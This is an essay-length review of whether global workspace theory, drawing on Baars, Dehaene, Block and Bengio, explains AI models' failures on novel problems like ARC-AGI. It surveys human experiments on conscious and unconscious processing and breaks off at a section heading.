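# Novel problems, conscious processing and the failures of frontier AI models

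## The question and the ideas it needs

Global workspace theory is an account of what conscious processing does in the brain. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a neural version, in which a store of small capacity broadcasts selected information to the brain's many specialised processes. On both versions people need this broadcast when they meet a situation that routine cannot handle. AI models, meanwhile, have failed badly on some tests that their designers meant to be new to them, among them ARC-AGI, a series of small puzzles and games whose rules the solver has to work out. It is tempting to put the theory and the failures together, in an inference with three steps:

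1. People deal with new problems by conscious processing.
2. AI models fail on new problems.
3. The models therefore lack something that conscious processing provides.

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, come closest to making the whole argument in print. They observe that people very often need conscious attention in new situations, and that machine learning lags well behind people when test conditions differ from training conditions. They argue that bigger datasets and more computing power are "important but insufficient" for closing this gap, and that designers must also supply further inductive biases, which are assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions over others. They base the biases they propose on conscious thought. Their argument is still current, but their verdict on machine learning predates today's models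 and needs checking against them.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) offer a later, more cautious version in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They write that a general system would have to recognise unfamiliar territory, judge which of its abilities apply, monitor its progress and change strategy when the current one is not working. They add that the lack of such self-monitoring "might explain some of the brittleness" of current systems. Self-monitoring is a different missing part from a broadcast. *Towards Conscious Service Robots* (2025) reports a distinction between two independent dimensions of conscious computation, the global availability of information and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own processing), so a machine might have either without the other. Only the claim about global availability follows directly from Baars and Dehaene.

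Each step is open to doubt. The claim about people is more tentative in its original source than in most retellings. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, list novel combinations of mental operations among the things that "seem to require consciousness", but they introduce the list as more speculative than the rest of their evidence. Conscious attention may also accompany work on a new problem without being what solves it. The claim about models depends on what was new to the model, which outsiders can seldom check because developers rarely publish their training data. It also depends on when the test took place, because scores have changed quickly.

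Even if both claims hold, the conclusion does not follow. If conscious processing is necessary for solving new problems, then a success is some evidence that it, or a substitute for it, is present. A failure is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because a system can have one necessary ingredient and lack another. We could infer absence from failure only if conscious processing were sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for solving new problems, and in people it isn't. A wide-awake adult who never learned algebra will fail a new algebra problem, and so will a good mathematician who has five seconds to solve it. Goyal and Bengio's own account of the mind also implies that conscious processing isn't sufficient. They hold that conscious thought relies on unconscious processing for much of its work, including the supply of candidate solutions when someone plans. A planner with only bad candidates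 will fail even if the broadcast works perfectly.

The adult without algebra and the mathematician without time correspond to the two main rival explanations of the models' failures. The first is a gap in training data, where the model was trained on too little of what the task needs. The second is too little search or adaptation, where the model had what it needed but did not try enough alternatives or could not adjust itself to the task while working on it. If the data had gaps, more training on problems of the same kind should fix the failure without any change to the model's design. If the search was too short, the same trained model should do better with more time or more attempts. If the model has no broadcast, more data and more search should both stop helping fairly soon, and adding a broadcast should help.

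Real cases will be less clear-cut. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise", and they accept that a learner whose assumptions are too weak can compensate with more data, possibly exponentially more. A model could therefore improve after extra training and still lack the mechanism. An improvement that took few examples and carried over to other kinds of problems would count against the claim that a mechanism is missing.

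### Conscious access and felt experience

The word "consciousness" covers at least two things, which the philosopher Ned Block separated in an influential paper, *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to have a pain or to see red. Block says that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it. A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block treats these three conditions as jointly sufficient but does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. The inference concerns only conscious access, meaning the state of information that a person can report, hold in mind and use for any task.

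Block illustrates the difference with someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along, but only at noon could think about it, mention it or get up and close the window. For the converse case, Block starts from real patients. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance what is there when an experimenter makes them choose. Block asks us to imagine a patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that he simply knows there is a horizontal line on his blind side, without any visual experience of it. That patient would have access without the experience. Block claims only that the idea of such a patient makes sense, not that one exists.

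The distinction matters for the AI argument because an older argument about people went wrong by overlooking it. The philosopher John Searle cited the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's reports of epileptic patients who, during a seizure, continued routine activities such as walking, driving home or playing the piano but could not make new decisions. Searle concluded that consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, gives behaviour its flexibility and creativity. Block replies that nobody had shown felt experience to be missing. A patient who walks through a crowd presumably sees the people he avoids. Penfield describes failures in planning and deciding, which belong to access. Block allows that a loss of experience might cause a loss of access, but he objects to assuming this and so crediting experience with a function that access obviously performs.

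It is easy to make the same mistake with machines. If a model fails on a new puzzle because information in one part of it cannot reach the parts that need it, the failure is evidence about access, not about whether the model feels anything. Success would not settle whether it does either. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) places the workspace criteria that researchers apply to AI on the access side of Block's distinction. Similarly, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic about its own model, Claude, claims to bear on access consciousness but not on whether Claude has experiences.

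Some theorists connect access with experience. Dehaene and Naccache postulate that the global availability of information is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state, and Chandaria and colleagues speculate that awareness might be how organisms monitor and control their own thinking. If either is right, evidence about access is also evidence about experience. But the three-step inference does not need that premise and is better supported without it.

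### Routine and new situations

A driver on the usual route home can chat to a passenger and arrive with hardly any memory of the junctions. The same driver in a hired car abroad, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road, stops chatting. Goyal and Bengio give a similar example, in which a driver meets a road block on the way home and may have to tell the passenger, "please let me drive". They suggest that conscious attention can focus on only one thing at a time, and the driver now needs it for the road.

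The driver in the foreign car can already steer, brake, read signs and judge the speed of an oncoming lorry. But the combination is new, and some old habits, such as which way to glance first before pulling out, have become dangerous. So the driver has to hold back a practised response while combining familiar skills in a new way. The theory credits conscious processing with solving this sort of problem. Someone who has never driven is worse off, because attention cannot immediately supply the missing skills.

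Dehaene and Naccache remark that tasks which at first demand conscious effort, such as driving, can become automatic with practice. After a month abroad, our driver can talk at the wheel again. Goyal and Bengio describe how knowledge starts out explicit, becomes habit, and may need conscious handling again when a rule changes. *Towards Conscious Service Robots* attributes the shift to habit to the slowness, effort and limited capacity of conscious processing.

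Newness therefore depends on the learner's history, and it is different from difficulty. Recognising a face takes a great deal of computation but no effort. Working out 21 − 8 takes almost no computation, but Dehaene and Naccache give it as an example of a task that needs conscious effort, because most people have not practised it until it is automatic. A novel problem, in the sense the inference requires, is one whose solution the solver cannot recall or produce automatically from practice. This matters for machines because their histories are so unlike ours. A puzzle that is new to every human tester may be routine for a model trained on thousands of similar ones, and a task any child has practised may be new to a model that has only read about it.

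The driver may use the extra attention for optimisation. *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (2021), which also contrasts a familiar road with an unfamiliar one, conjectures that the extra time goes into optimisation, which takes longer when the input is unfamiliar. If this is right, part of what looks like the special contribution of consciousness in people is search, and the broadcast and search explanations are hard to separate in people too.

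### Language models and what surrounds them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which sets its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. They then train it further to behave as an assistant rather than merely continue the text it receives. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so the model must solve a new problem using those weights and the text it is given, unless someone lets it change its weights while it works on the problem.

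A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to work on a problem in writing, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Two summaries of the same international report on AI safety describe this process differently. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that reasoning models generate several outcomes and compare them before settling on an answer, while Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* says that they break problems down into smaller steps. A chain of thought can do both. Comparing candidate answers is search in the ordinary sense, but working in steps need not be, since a well-practised procedure also has steps. The chain of thought is also not a full record of how the model reached its answer, because much of the computation happens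 inside the network and is never written out.

The harness is the software around the model. In a game-based test, it converts each screen into something the model can read, carries out the model's chosen move and returns the next screen. It usually also determines how much of the earlier play is included in the model's input, and whether the model can keep notes or run programs. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Because the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, it is risky to infer from a low score what the network itself lacks.

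Researchers often describe newness for a machine in statistical terms. A model's training examples come from some distribution, a range of cases in which some are common and others rare or absent. An input is out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from those examples, as British traffic would for a driving system trained only on French roads. Goyal and Bengio point out that the standard theory of machine learning assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and gives no guarantees without this assumption. A model can succeed on a changed distribution only if something carries over from the old one, as steering and braking do between French and British roads. Goyal and Bengio suggest measuring this success by how many examples of the new kind a learner needs, from none to a handful.

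Goyal and Bengio treat new situations and changes of distribution as the same thing, which is close enough for their purpose, but the two can differ. A question with odd spelling may be unlike anything in the training text and still have a standard answer. A request for the product of two long numbers may look just like thousands of arithmetic problems in the training text, but the model still has to work out the answer.

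## How broadcast is supposed to deal with a new situation

Global workspace theorists explain the difference between recalling an answer and working one out by how the brain divides its labour. Many specialised processes, such as those that recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body upright, run side by side, mostly without consciousness. They are very good at the jobs evolution or practice has fitted them for. Conscious capacity looks small in comparison. Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, notes that people can keep only about seven separate items in immediate memory and can follow only one of two stories heard at once. His explanation for such a narrow bottleneck in so large a brain is that whatever passes through it becomes available to nearly everything else in the brain.

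Baars compares the arrangement to a theatre. Attention is the spotlight, the actor in it is whatever a person is conscious of at that moment, and the audience in the dark is the specialised processes. The whole audience hears the actor's line, and each member uses it as best they can. In one of his examples, a person asked what 20 × 13 is will be conscious of the question and the answer, but not of the work done in the brief pause between them.

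Baars's most striking example is biofeedback. Experimenters can pick up the electrical activity of one motor neuron in a volunteer's spine and play it back over headphones. The volunteer has never practised controlling a single neuron and doesn't know how to do it, yet Baars reports that people have learned to play drumrolls on one within half an hour. On his account, once the sound is conscious, it reaches whichever unconscious systems can influence the neuron, and they handle the details. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) compares the broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes out to everyone because nobody can know in advance exactly whose help will be needed.

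Baars lists nine functions of consciousness, the first of which is adaptation. The more novelty people meet, he writes, the more conscious involvement they need to learn and to solve problems. Ready-made responses work well in predictable situations, but in unpredictable ones he considers the capacity of consciousness to organise existing knowledge in new ways "indispensable". This claim covers only knowledge a person already has, and an adult who never learned algebra has no algebra to organise.

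Part of the link between novelty and consciousness may also be a matter of definition. In Baars's original 1988 theory, as Baars and colleagues summarise it, one property of a conscious event is that it is informative, meaning that the brain adapts widely to something new in it and then gets used to it. If newness is part of the definition, the link between the two is not a discovery. The testable part of the thesis is that people fail at new problems when the broadcast is missing. Testing it requires an independent sign of consciousness, such as what people can report.

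Dehaene and Naccache started from experiments showing how much the brain can do without consciousness, and asked what it still needs consciousness for. Their tentative list includes keeping information active after its source has gone. For example, some visual illusions make an object look longer or shorter than it is. People who reach for the object at once open their fingers to nearly the right width, so some part of the brain has registered the true size even though they misjudge it. If they have to wait briefly before reaching, their grip starts to follow the illusion, because the accurate but unconscious information does not survive the delay.

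Another ability on the list is starting an action unprompted. Patients with blindsight, the condition on which Block based his imaginary case, never reach for an unseen object of their own accord. The last is combining mental operations in a novel way, especially when this means holding back a habit. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that nobody can plan a new strategy, evaluate it, control its execution or correct its errors unconsciously, and they propose the feeling of mental effort as a marker of conscious processing. An unfamiliar problem will usually require the other two abilities as well, because partial results have to stay available and some moves have to be made without anything in the situation triggering them.

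### From a failed habit to a new one

Dehaene and Naccache propose that the brain can perform a task unconsciously only if it already has a specialised process, which they call a module, for each step, and these modules are suitably connected. The driver in the foreign hired car has the modules but not the right connections, so no existing chain of modules can carry out the task.

Attention then strengthens the activity of one module, such as the one that has registered a lorry coming from the unexpected side. If this activity is strong enough and lasts long enough, it excites neurons with long-range connections, which are especially dense at the front of the brain. These neurons send back signals that strengthen the activity further. Dehaene and Naccache expect that this loop must stay stable for at least about a tenth of a second. Once the loop sustains itself, an event called ignition,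 the driver is conscious of the lorry. The workspace can hold only one such state at a time, so other contents have to wait.

While the state lasts, every connected system can use the information. Dehaene and Naccache list five kinds of system: perception, action, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Modules with no direct connection can affect each other, so a warning that the clerk at the hire desk gave an hour ago can change where the driver looks. The thesis depends on this linking of processes that have never worked together before.

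Dehaene and Naccache still have to explain how the brain finds a linkage that works, and they want to do so without putting a little person inside the head who knows the answer. They suppose that combinations of workspace neurons become active partly at random, within limits set by the person's goals and surroundings, and that the brain keeps the combinations that suit the situation. Dehaene and Changeux (2005) point to their earlier simulations, which used this kind of spontaneous activity to search for the correct rule in a card-sorting test and for a multistep solution to a planning puzzle. The theory therefore includes a search, which is another reason the broadcast and search explanations are hard to separate.

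If the new combination keeps working, direct connections between the modules grow strong enough to carry the task, which frees the workspace for something else. Dehaene and Naccache derive a prediction from this that they call counter-intuitive. Setting up a new pathway takes conscious processing, but once an instruction has set it up, even a stimulus the person never consciously sees can be processed through it. An unseen stimulus should not be able to determine which pathway is used.

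### A simulated workspace at work

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, turned the account into a small computer simulation. They used the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. Most people are so practised at reading that the word gets in the way.

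The network has four units for colour words, four for ink colours and four for the spoken names. Each word and each ink colour has a direct connection to its name, and the connections from words are stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. Alongside these sit the workspace units, with random and patchy connections to and from the rest. The activity S of an excitatory unit follows the rule

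S = sigmoid(A × F(D))

where D is the summed input from units higher in the hierarchy, A is the summed input from all other units, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. F(D) is close to 0 when D is strongly negative, exactly 1 when D is zero, and close to 2 when D is strongly positive. The workspace can therefore mute the input to a specialised unit or at most double it.

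Two signals govern the workspace. A reward signal R follows each response, +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. An error halves the temporary strength of the connections between workspace units that were active together, so a pattern of activity that fails tends to break up. A vigilance signal raises or lowers the activity of the whole workspace. It loses a tenth of its value after each correct response and moves halfway towards 1 after each error. If it starts at 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6, and about ten correct responses then bring it back to 0.2.

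Dehaene and colleagues started with two easy tasks, naming a colour and reading a word, which the direct connections handled without the workspace. After trial 20 of a run of 200, they switched the task without warning to naming the ink colour. The network kept reading the words and made a series of errors, vigilance jumped, and varying patterns of workspace units switched on. After about 30 trials of searching, the network settled on a pattern that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. Workspace activity then stayed high, even on trials where word and ink agreed, and any lapse in it immediately led to an error and a burst of renewed activity. The direct connections slowly changed until they could do the task alone, and workspace activity stopped. Other runs, from different random starting connections, always reached the same kind of solution, after about 5 to 50 trials.

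The task was new to the network only in a limited sense. The network could already name colours, and Dehaene and colleagues say that the crucial factor was its patchy wiring, which ensured that some part of the workspace had suitable connections from the start. The network had to find which part to activate. It did not detect that the task was new. Its vigilance rose because of errors, and the 1998 paper lists novelty detection among the features still to be added. The network also received external feedback on every response, which people facing a new problem often lack.

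The rule for lasting changes raises a further doubt about how much the workspace contributed. The weight w of a connection between two excitatory units changes after each response by

Δw = ε × R × S_pre × (2 × S_post − 1)

where ε is a small learning rate, S_pre is the activity of the sending unit and S_post that of the receiving unit. Suppose the network wrongly reads the word. R is −1, so the connection from the word to the name it produced gets weaker. The connection from the ink colour to the correct name gets stronger, because that name's unit was inactive and the two minus signs cancel. Enough errors of this kind should let the ink win with no workspace at all. Dehaene and colleagues report no run without the workspace, but on their own equations such a network would probably learn the task in the end, after many more mistakes. The workspace would then have bought fast adjustment, which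 is worth a great deal to an animal in danger, rather than an ability that practice could never supply.

### Finding what is relevant

The simulated workspace had only a dozen words, colours and names, whereas a person has a lifetime of knowledge. In a new situation, habit no longer picks out the part of that knowledge that matters. This is a version of what philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem. The Conscious Entities blog post *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) traces it to early AI programs that moved blocks around. After each move, a program had to update the block's position and also record that every other piece of information was unchanged.

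The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw a much broader obstacle here for cognitive science, because a person's thinking can draw on information from any field, and it is hard to explain how without a first step that sorts the relevant from the irrelevant. Shanahan and Baars, in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005), reply that a global workspace makes an explicit sorting step unnecessary. The workspace broadcasts the problem, the specialised processes all work on it in parallel, and those with something to contribute compete to supply the next broadcast. This produces a single train of thought that draws at each step on many processes working at once. Shanahan and Baars give particular attention to reasoning by analogy, where help may come from a field with no obvious connection to the problem.

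This makes the search for relevant knowledge much faster, but it doesn't fully answer Fodor's question. Each process learned to recognize which problems concern it from earlier problems, so a sufficiently strange problem might get no useful response from any of them. The competition also needs some way to rank information from memory against information from vision. Shanahan and Baars cautiously conclude that consciousness may go together with a solution to the frame problem in the biological brain.

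### Versions of the thesis for machines

Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider applied the theory to AI in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017). They call unconscious processing C0 and distinguish two kinds of conscious computation. C1 is global availability, and C2 is metacognition, which includes a sense of one's own certainty and errors. They judged that the AI systems of the time mostly performed C0 processing.

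In his 2025–26 lecture course, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, Dehaene illustrates the levels with a car's low-fuel light. A driver who notices it can look for a petrol station, mention it to a passenger or decide to turn back. The car has the same information but can't use it in any of these ways. With C1, the fuel reading would be available to the navigation system and every other system on board. With C2, the car would also represent which modules it has, how fast they work and how likely each is to be right. Dehaene adds that a machine could link error detection to search, so that a doubtful answer would make it look for another way to reach an answer.

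Repairing a failed habit draws on both levels, because noticing the failure belongs to C2. Dehaene also describes current machines as collections of special-purpose programs, in which one program may hold information that the others don't use. That description fits the car better than it fits a language model, which is a single network.

Yoshua Bengio gave the idea a statistical form in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). A prior is an inductive bias in the form of probabilities. Bengio imagines a learner with a very large internal state, from which attention selects a few concepts at a time. These few make up the conscious state, which the system broadcasts and which shapes what it does next. Such a bottleneck is useful only if a few concepts are often enough to say something true and informative, as in "if the glass falls, it will probably break". Bengio therefore assumes that the probability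 of any overall state of the world has the form

P(v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ f₁(V₁) × f₂(V₂) × … × fₘ(Vₘ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the high-level concepts and each factor f depends only on a small group V of them. The technical name for this structure is a sparse factor graph.

Goyal and Bengio later used the same assumption to explain how a learner might cope with a change of distribution. They suppose that such changes usually come from an intervention on one or a few high-level concepts. For the driver abroad, that concept is the side of the road. A learner that keeps its knowledge in small separate pieces has to revise only the pieces that involve the changed concept. If its knowledge is all tangled together, it may have to relearn a lot. But this benefit comes from how the learner has organised its knowledge, and it might acquire that organisation without any bottleneck operating while it solves a problem.

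### Recruited, necessary or sufficient

These authors all connect broadcast with novelty, but the connection could be any of the following:

- People usually recruit broadcast when they meet a novel problem.
- Broadcast is necessary for solving a novel problem.
- Broadcast is sufficient for solving a novel problem, given competent specialised processes.

Baars says that more novelty calls for more conscious involvement, which is at least a claim that novelty recruits conscious processing. Dehaene and colleagues likewise predicted that brain areas rich in workspace neurons would become active when a nonroutine task appears and less active as it becomes routine, and brain-imaging studies of practice broadly support this. None of this shows that a machine needs broadcast to handle a new situation, just as the fact that people usually move pianos by hand doesn't show that a crane needs hands.

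Dehaene and Naccache go further and tentatively claim that broadcast is necessary for solving new problems, though only in people. Baars seems to agree when he uses the word "indispensable". Their reason is that the brain's modules do not share information freely, so something has to connect them when a task needs a new combination. A machine made of separate modules would have the same problem. It should do well where its designers or its training had already made the right connections, and fail elsewhere however long it ran. But if every part of a machine can already read what the other parts are doing, the argument does not apply, and the machine might solve new problems with no special broadcast. One clear success of that kind would refute the claim that broadcast is necessary in all systems, but not the claim about people.

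None of these authors claims that broadcast is sufficient for solving new problems. Baars comes closest when he says that consciousness of biofeedback is enough to establish control, but in that case the nervous system already contains pathways that can do the controlling. Inferring from a machine's failure that it lacks broadcast requires assuming that broadcast is sufficient, and even then the inference works only if the machine's parts are competent.

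Goyal and Bengio's claim is about how many examples a machine needs. It is easier to test than the others because it doesn't require deciding whether a machine has a broadcast in the full sense. It would also still hold if a machine eventually succeeded, provided the machine needed enough examples to do so.

### Whether consciousness does the work

The philosopher David Rosenthal doubts that consciousness adds much function. In *Consciousness and its function* (2008), he considers the benefits usually credited to conscious thoughts, such as those in reasoning, planning and intentional action. He argues that they come from what the thoughts are about and how they relate to one another, and that a thought has these properties whether or not it is conscious. On his theory, a thought is conscious when the person has a further thought that makes them aware of having it. The further thought lets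 the person report the first one but need not change what the first one leads to.

A workspace theorist can accept much of this. If the driver's judgement about the lorry affects the steering only by reaching the systems that control the hands, then its reaching them matters. Rosenthal could agree and still deny that this is what makes the judgement conscious. The argument about AI depends only on the broadcast, whether or not broadcast is what makes a judgement conscious.

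But Rosenthal's doubt does weaken the evidence that people rely on the broadcast. Experimenters identify conscious processing largely by what people report, and awareness could merely accompany whatever lets them form a new strategy. One candidate is the strength of the signal. Dehaene and Naccache cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons that respond to faces fired for about 50 milliseconds when a second image masked the face, and for up to 350 milliseconds when the face was unmasked. An unseen stimulus may fail to guide a new strategy because its effect on the brain is weak and brief. On the workspace theory, strong and lasting activity is part of conscious access, so this would hardly be a rival explanation.

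Blindsight helps to separate the effects of a weak signal from those of lacking conscious access, because the signal in blindsight is not always weak. Dehaene and Naccache report that some patients point to unseen objects as accurately as people with normal sight do, but none starts such a movement unprompted. This supports their claim that intentional action needs conscious access. It is weaker evidence about novel combinations, because pointing at a target is a highly practised action.

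## What people can and cannot do with new material without awareness

Testing the thesis properly takes material that is new to the person. People can detect something new, learn a regularity, or solve a new problem. Someone who moves into an old house detects something new when they notice an unfamiliar creak on the first night. They have learned a regularity if, after two weeks, they expect the boiler to rumble at six, even though they never set out to learn this. They solve a new problem if a pipe bursts, the shutoff valve is stuck, and they find another way to stop the water. Baars ties both learning and solving to consciousness, whereas the list Dehaene and Naccache drew up in 2001 is mainly about solving. Most experiments are about detecting and learning, which are easier to study in a laboratory.

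### What practice changes in the brain

The best-known evidence that new tasks recruit the front of the brain comes from Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994), in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*. They scanned volunteers who looked at nouns and either said a fitting verb for each, such as "cut" for "knife", or repeated the noun. At first, the left prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner side of the frontal lobes) and two regions further back were more active when volunteers found a verb than when they repeated the noun. After less than 15 minutes of practice, activity in all these regions had dropped significantly, and the circuitry looked the same as for repetition. A new list of nouns brought the activity back.

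The instruction was the same for the new list, so practice had given the volunteers ready answers to particular nouns rather than making the general skill of finding verbs automatic. This fits the idea that a problem is novel when the solver has no stored solution to it. *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* (Petersen and colleagues, 1998) describes similar changes when people practise tracing a maze. However, Landau and colleagues (2004) found the results of practice studies inconsistent, and suggested that differences in the tasks and the length of practice might explain some of the inconsistency.

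The volunteers in these scans saw every noun clearly both before and after practice, so the scans compare more effort with less, not conscious with unconscious processing. They therefore do not show that solving a new problem depends on conscious access. People also tend to be slower and make more mistakes on an unpractised task, and either could raise activity at the front of the brain. Activity in a region also does not prove that the task depends on that region.

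Researchers can test whether a brain region is needed for a task by disturbing it. Jansma, van Raalten and colleagues (2013) did this with 19 volunteers in *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*. In each run, volunteers memorised five consonants and then judged whether each of ten further letters belonged to the set. Some sets were new, and others they had practised for about 25 minutes. The researchers used brain scans to find the spots in each person's left prefrontal and parietal cortex that were most active with new sets. They then applied bursts of magnetic pulses to those spots while the volunteer was judging a letter, and compared the results with those of a sham coil.

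Prefrontal pulses made people miss more letters that belonged to the set, and this effect was significantly larger for new sets than for practised ones. Parietal pulses impaired performance about equally on both. Neither kind of pulse affected reaction times or the rejection of letters outside the set. So the prefrontal cortex contributes more when the material is new, which scans alone could not establish. But the volunteers had to keep a new set actively in mind, whereas a practised set was already in long-term memory, and Jansma and colleagues think the prefrontal cortex was mainly maintaining and comparing letters. All the letters were visible, so the experiment did not test awareness.

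### Making a stimulus invisible

To vary awareness, experimenters need a stimulus that affects the brain even though the person cannot report it. In masking, they flash a word or digit very briefly and show another image in the same place just before or after it. In continuous flash suppression, rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye can hide, for a second or more, a still picture shown to the other eye.

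Experimenters also have to establish that the person was unaware of the stimulus. They can ask on each trial whether the person saw anything, or they can count a stimulus as unseen only if the person does no better than chance when made to guess about it. Dehaene (2009), in *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, defends asking. People often guess better than chance while denying that they saw anything, so the chance criterion would count too many stimuli as seen. It also requires proof that performance is exactly at chance, which depends on how many trials the experimenter runs. A person can also be at chance on one task and above it on another.

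In an experiment Dehaene describes, participants rated how visible a masked digit was and judged whether it was larger or smaller than 5. Ratings and accuracy were low when the mask quickly followed the digit, and both jumped when the delay reached about 50 milliseconds. On some trials with shorter delays, participants reported not seeing the digit but still judged it better than chance.

When experimenters ask people whether they saw something, a cautious person who caught a faint glimpse may say no. Successes on "unseen" trials are therefore doubtful evidence of unconscious processing, since they may have depended on faint awareness. Failures are more informative, because any unreported glimpses should have helped.

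Researchers agree that unseen stimuli can have many effects, whichever measure they use. Kouider and Dehaene (2007), in *Levels of processing during non-conscious perception*, call it well established that these stimuli can activate a broad variety of processes. In a 1998 experiment that Dehaene describes, people pressed one button for numbers above 5 and another for numbers below 5. A hidden number preceded each visible one. People responded faster to a 6 after a hidden 9 than after a hidden 1, and the hidden number partially biased the brain area that controls movement towards one response. The experimenters had assigned the buttons arbitrarily and switched them halfway through. This supports Dehaene and Naccache's prediction that an unseen stimulus can follow a pathway that a conscious instruction has recently set up.

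### Detecting a change and learning a pattern

*Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities* (Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) introduced the local-global test, the experiment that best separates detecting from learning. Listeners hear short series of five sounds. In some series all five are the same, and in others the last one differs. This local change is easy to detect by comparing each sound with the one before.

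The global pattern depends on which type of series is more common. In some blocks, 80% of series end with the odd sound, and 20% consist of five identical sounds. A series of identical sounds is then surprising, although no sound in it differs from its neighbours. To detect this, the brain has to keep track of whole series over many seconds.

In healthy listeners, the odd last sound produces an early response in the auditory cortex, even if they are busy with a visual task. A rare series produces a later and more widespread response, but only if they are paying attention and aware of the pattern. Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues (2012), in *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities*, gave the test to patients who could not communicate. They made 100 recordings, discarded about a third, mostly because of poor signal, and analysed the remaining 65, from 49 patients.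 Some patients were clearly conscious, some were minimally conscious, with limited signs such as reliably following a moving object with their eyes, and some were in a vegetative state, awake but showing no purposeful behaviour.

| Group | Recordings | Response to the local change | Response to the global surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Conscious patients | 13 | 8 | 7 |
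| Minimally conscious patients | 28 | 9 | 4 |
| Patients in a vegetative state | 24 | 6 | 2 |

A quarter of the recordings from vegetative patients contained the response to the local change. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, add that this simpler kind of prediction continues in sleep and coma. The brain can therefore detect at least simple novelty without conscious access, so novelty alone doesn't require the workspace.

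The response to the global surprise appeared almost only in patients with some sign of consciousness. The two vegetative patients who showed it both recovered behavioural signs of consciousness within four days, while only two of the 20 other vegetative patients did so within a week. Faugeras and colleagues suspect that doctors had misclassified the two who responded. If so, every patient with the response was conscious. But the response was missing from 30 of the 41 recordings of patients who were at least minimally conscious, so doctors can conclude very little from its absence.

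The test is also easier than most learning. Faugeras and colleagues told their patients that one series would keep repeating and asked them to count the rare ones, so the patients had to remember a pattern but did not have to discover that there was one. Marti, Thibault and Dehaene (2014), in *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary with Context?*, found that people could learn such long-range patterns while doing a visual task. But the task did not distract them completely, so the result does not show learning without attention.

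Conditioning experiments also suggest that the important factor is holding information over time. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they are aware of the connection. Dehaene and Naccache hold that a gap of a second or two between the tone and the puff makes conscious access necessary, because something has to keep the tone active in the meantime. However, Faugeras and colleagues mention that some patients whom doctors had classed as vegetative learned to blink even with the gap. We can't tell from this result alone whether those patients were conscious or whether people can bridge a gap without conscious access.

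### Learning rules that nobody can state

Artificial grammars provide the classic evidence against tying learning to consciousness. In *Implicit learning of artificial grammars* (1967), the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters without telling them that rules had generated the strings. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%. People in experiments like this can rarely say what the rules are.

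It is less clear what they had learned. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau (1990) had some people study only the permitted pairs of letters, never whole strings. These people judged new strings about as well as those who had studied whole strings, once the experimenters excluded strings that began with a forbidden letter. Knowing which letters often go together is enough for much of the task, and people can recognise familiar pairs. Their knowledge may have been conscious but limited to small pieces that did not add up to a statement of the rules.

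Even on the more generous reading, Reber's result shows that people can use a regularity without being able to describe it. His participants saw every letter clearly, so the result is not evidence that people can learn a regularity from material they never consciously saw.

*Unconscious relational inference recruits the hippocampus* (2012), by Thomas Reber, Katharina Henke and colleagues, reports evidence that people can combine new information without awareness. Participants were shown brief pairs of words, masked to keep them out of awareness. Some pairs shared a word, such as "winter" with "red" and "red" with "computer". About a minute later, participants judged whether two visible words, such as "winter" and "computer", belonged together. The link through "red" affected their decisions. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, increased when pairs overlapped and predicted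 the later decisions. Henke had argued in 2010 that memory systems differ in how they process information, not in whether they need consciousness.

If the effect is reliable, it is the hardest of these results to reconcile with a strict version of the thesis, because the brain combined two new pieces of information that never reached awareness. But the combining may have been simple. Both pairs contain "red", so activity in the memory of "winter" could spread to "computer" without any reasoning. The participants also already knew all the words and only had to judge whether words were related, which is very different from working out a way round an obstacle.

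### Chaining steps and holding back a habit

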